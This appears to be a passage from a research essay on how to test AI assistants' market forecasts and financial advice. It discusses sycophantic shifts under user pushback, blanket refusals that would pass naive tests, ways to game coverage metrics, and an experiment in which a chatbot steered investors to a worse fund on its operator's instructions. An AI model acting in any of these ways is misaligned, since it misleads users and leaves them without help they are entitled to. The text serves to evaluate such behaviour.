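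An assistant's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so a single pair is weak evidence. If the average gap over 50 pairs is 6 points and the standard deviation of the gaps is 15, the standard error is 15 / √50, or about 2.1 points, so the true average gap is probably between 2 and 10 points. The tester can measure the gap without waiting for the market to move. The pairs should come from different claims, because 50 rewordings of one claim would show only how the assistant handles that claim.

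Most users don't ask for a percentage, and asking for one may make the assistant more careful. The tester should run some pairs without that request and have readers who can't see the user's message judge how likely each answer makes a fall sound. The wallstreetbets study used a language model to make these judgments.

The same method can detect other biases. Choukhmane and colleagues added a sentence such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests, and GPT-5.2 recommended holding more in diversified share funds when told the writer was a man. The stated gender accounted for about a third of the difference between the advice men and women received, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest.

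### Measuring coverage

The tester next asks for 80% ranges on questions that will resolve after the model's training cutoff, and preferably after the day of the test, so that a web search can't find the answers. Questions about the next week or month will resolve before the developer replaces the model. However, a model whose ranges contain about 80% of outcomes a month ahead may not do as well a year ahead.

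Suppose 60 of 100 ranges catch the outcome. If the questions are unrelated, the standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 10 points. The assistant's true coverage is probably between 50% and 70%, so its ranges are too narrow. If its true coverage were 80%, it would catch 60 or fewer less than once in 100,000 such tests. It would usually catch between 72 and 88, so a result of 75 would be no cause for complaint.

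This calculation fails if the outcomes are related. Suppose the tester asks 100 times on the same day where the S&P 500 will be in a month. The ranges will be similar and there will be only one outcome, so probably nearly all of them will contain it or nearly all will miss it. The tester would learn about as much from asking once. Asking about 100 different shares is better, but a crash that month would push many of them below their ranges.

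A standard formula gives the number of unrelated forecasts that a group of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts in the group, and ρ is the correlation between their successes. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.2 between forecasts made on the same date and 0 between forecasts made on different dates.

| How the tester gets 100 ranges | Effective number | Margin of error around 60% |
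|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated questions | 100 | ±10 points |
| 10 questions on each of 10 dates | 36 | ±16 points |
| 100 different questions on one date | 5 | ±44 points |
| One question asked 100 times | 1 | Too few to calculate |

If an assistant answers 100 questions on one date and 60 of its ranges contain the outcome, that would still be consistent with true coverage of 80%. The tester should therefore spread the questions over many dates and subjects, such as exchange rates, wheat prices and unemployment. The dates also need to be far enough apart, because one-year forecasts made a week apart cover nearly the same year and so mostly succeed or fail together.

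Coverage alone is easy to game. An assistant could give absurdly wide ranges on 80 questions and absurdly narrow ones on the other 20, and its coverage would be a perfect 80%. The statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score in 1972 that prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an 80% range, it is

score = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

A lower score is better. If the S&P 500 ends at 6,500, a range of 6,000 to 10,000 scores 4,000, which is its width. A range of 7,000 to 8,000 scores 6,000, which is its width of 1,000 plus 10 times the 500 points by which it missed. If the index ends at 7,500, the narrow range scores only 1,000. Over many questions, an assistant gets the best average score by giving ranges where it assigns a 10% chance to the result falling below the range and a 10% chance to it falling above.

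The tester should calculate the same score for ranges based only on past volatility. If the assistant scores worse than this simple formula, it would be better off using the formula. For yes-or-no questions, the tester can compare the assistant's Brier scores with those of the market price, as ForecastBench does.

### Adding scripted pushback

After the assistant's first answer, the tester sends a fixed series of replies, like those of the user who insisted that the index would pass 9,000. In the first few, the tester applies pressure without evidence. In the last, the tester reports a real jump in the index that the assistant can look up. The assistant should change its estimate only after this last reply, which is included because otherwise an assistant that never changed its estimate would get the best score.

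Estimates can also drift for no particular reason, so the tester needs some conversations in which the user only asks the assistant to review its answer. Suppose the estimate moves more than five points toward the user's view in 12 of 40 conversations with pushback and 3 of 40 without it. The difference is 22.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.4. The pushback probably has an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

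Testers can also vary the user's financial knowledge, since an assistant that resists pressure from a beginner might yield to someone who sounds like a professional. *Between the Lines* (2026), a study of how to detect investment advice in long conversations, varies this knowledge up to expert level.

### Making refusals costly

An assistant that answered every question with "I can't predict the market" would be useless, but it would pass all of these tests. It would give bullish and bearish users the same answer, give no ranges that could turn out wrong, and never change its answer under pressure.

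One solution is for the tester to fill in the missing forecasts, entering 50% when an assistant won't give a probability and a range twice as wide as the formula's when it won't give a range. Refusing then usually lowers the assistant's score, but by less than a confident mistake would.

Graders should also score whole replies for helpfulness. They might give one point for an accurate and relevant number, one for explaining where it came from, and two for helping with the decision behind the question. They might deduct two points for a false statement and give none for a bare refusal. A reply that says nobody can predict the direction, gives the odds of a fall, and asks when the user needs the money could earn all four points.

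The graders shouldn't know which assistant wrote a reply. They also shouldn't be the users who made the claims, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. AI graders are cheaper but need checking. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had two AI models compare explanations of investment recommendations. Their average agreement was between 0.44 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

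The tester should set a minimum score for each part of the test instead of averaging the results, because a friendly, well-explained reply doesn't make up for 80% ranges that contain only 60% of outcomes.

### Audits of financial answers

Published audits mostly test facts and general advice. In a recent one, Saturn, a UK company that supplies AI to financial advice firms, asked 17 current models 121 questions, five times each, and 57% of the answers failed (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). The questions covered subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, so we can infer little from the result about how well assistants answer questions about market forecasts.

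Saturn failed 57% of the answers, but an answer could fail without containing a false statement if it lacked any required figure, rule, warning or deadline. Incomplete answers made up 55.5% of the failures, or about 32% of all answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures (about 3.5% of all answers), and out-of-date guidance made up 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers).

A standard like this is very hard to meet. If an answer needed ten items and a model got each of them right 92% of the time, independently, it would pass only

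0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%

of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate that Saturn reported. For some questions the strict standard is appropriate, because leaving out a tax deadline can cost someone a lot of money. But a tester should count omissions and false statements separately. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a nearly complete answer gets the same score as a refusal.

Saturn has an interest in showing that consumers need advisers, so its comparison between models is probably more useful than the headline. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% on hard questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so someone testing a free assistant shouldn't rely on results from the paid version.

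Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked 32 models to build portfolios for 64 hypothetical investors and found that the models could generally give suitable advice. The portfolios' past performance matched that of professionally managed ones, but look-ahead bias makes that result weak evidence of forecasting skill.

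Ross and Lo gave four GPT models 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investments, then worked out which facts about a client best predicted the recommended portfolio. For most of the models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and the time until the client needed the money were secondary, and income hardly mattered. A reader checking individual answers would probably miss this problem. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the facts more evenly. Requiring the models to search the web helped in some cases but not in others.

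Risk tolerance should matter a great deal, though nobody knows exactly how much. But confident users are likely to describe themselves as willing to take risks, and an assistant that relies on this description could advise them to put next year's house deposit into shares. A tester can check for this by changing only the date when the user needs the money and seeing whether the answer changes.

### What people do with the advice

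A good answer is of little value if it doesn't help people make better decisions. In a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). The figure doesn't show whether they would have done better without the advice. Pearl.com is a platform for professional services, so it may gain if people distrust chatbots.

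*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) provides better evidence. It links investors' questions and the AI's answers to the investors' later trades. The data came from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Gupta, who supervises Baldinger's doctorate, knows of no earlier study that made this link (*Your Portfolio on AI*, 2026).

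Baldinger estimated that using the assistant shifted 7.6 percentage points of investors' portfolios from individual stocks to index funds. Investors started using it at different times, so she could compare changes in new users' portfolios with changes among those who had not started yet. For example, if new users raised their share in index funds by 10 points while the others raised theirs by 2.4, the estimated effect would be 7.6 points.

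Baldinger also estimated return loss, the expected return that investors give up by diversifying poorly. If a portfolio has an expected return of 7% and a diversified one with the same risk would have 8%, the return loss is one percentage point. Using the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 points, or about $430 a year on $100,000. The reduction was 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios.

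These are gains in expected returns, not returns investors have already earned. People also chose when to start using the assistant, and the comparison can't fully rule out that some started because they had already decided to tidy up their investments. But the result is encouraging, because an assistant that merely agreed with its users would probably have left them with the stocks they already liked.

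An assistant can also make decisions worse if its operator wants it to. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an online experiment with 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 played investors and the others played advisers or banks. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9% at the end, and the other took 6 units and 3%. For someone who invested 45 units each time, the first fund was better whatever the index did:

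(45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1, compared with (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8

For someone who invested 100 units, the second fund was better. Every investor therefore had a correct answer that didn't depend on a forecast or on their attitude to risk. The table shows how many chose correctly.

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed financial interest | 90% | 35% |
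| Person without financial training, paid to persuade | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose correctly. Each figure for the advised investors comes from about 300 people, so the large effects are unlikely to be due to chance. Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest made no detectable difference.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, could do the arithmetic. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. Its bad advice came from its instructions. Testing only the underlying model would miss this, so the test has to use the finished product, with the operator's instructions in place. It should also include questions about the operator's own funds.

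### Whether shared assistants make traders act alike

Advice that is harmless for one person could cause trouble if millions receive it at once. Models tend to recommend the same companies. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Vanguard was the most frequently recommended fund company for all seven models tested, with 24% to 90% of recommendations. That is fairly harmless if it leads people to hold diversified funds, but it would be more worrying if the models all favored the same few shares.

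*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to test whether ChatGPT affects trading. It compares five-minute intervals during each outage with the same times on the previous five trading days. Private investors traded about 6% less during the outages, which suggests some of them were using ChatGPT to trade. Share prices also moved together less. A single common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in short-term returns across the market during outages and 17.0% at the comparison times.

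He concludes that ChatGPT makes private investors' beliefs more alike and leads them to overreact together. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall further in the few minutes after heavy selling by private investors, then recover within days. This pattern was weaker during outages, though some of the differences were only marginally significant.

The evidence for herding is indirect, because the data in He's study did not include what anyone asked or records of individual accounts. If ChatGPT makes investors act alike, their trades should be less one-sided during an outage, but the average imbalance between buying and selling did not change significantly. Fewer trades could also reduce price swings even if the remaining investors disagreed as much as before.

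The effect of AI may depend on where people use it. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that AI use on Seeking Alpha, a site for investment analysis, was associated with more informative trading by private investors. On wallstreetbets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and preceded greater volatility. These are correlations, and AI use on wallstreetbets tended to rise after surges in buying, so the excitement may have preceded the AI use.

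Testing one conversation at a time can't detect herding. A tester can at least pose as 100 different users, ask the same question each time, and count how often the assistant names the same stock. It's a good sign if the assistant gives these users consistent odds, but not if it recommends the same stock to all of them.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have mostly studied forecasts and behavior separately. ForecastBench measures how well models predict events, and *AI managed household portfolios* measures how well the shares models pick perform, but neither measures what users do next. Baldinger and Greubel and colleagues measured people's choices, but the choices they studied, diversifying and comparing fees, don't require a forecast.

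No published study seems to have measured what happens when people bring an assistant a confident prediction and get an honest range of outcomes in reply. They might make better decisions, ignore the range, or switch to a chatbot that agrees with them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning such users to receive a point forecast, a refusal, or a range with reasons. They could then record how likely the users thought their original prediction was, how much they bought or sold, and whether they still had the money they needed a year later.

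Suppose 20% of frightened users sell everything after a refusal and 15% do so after an honest range. Researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to recruit over many months, because people who joined in the same week would all face the same market, and a crash soon afterwards could make selling look wise for everyone.
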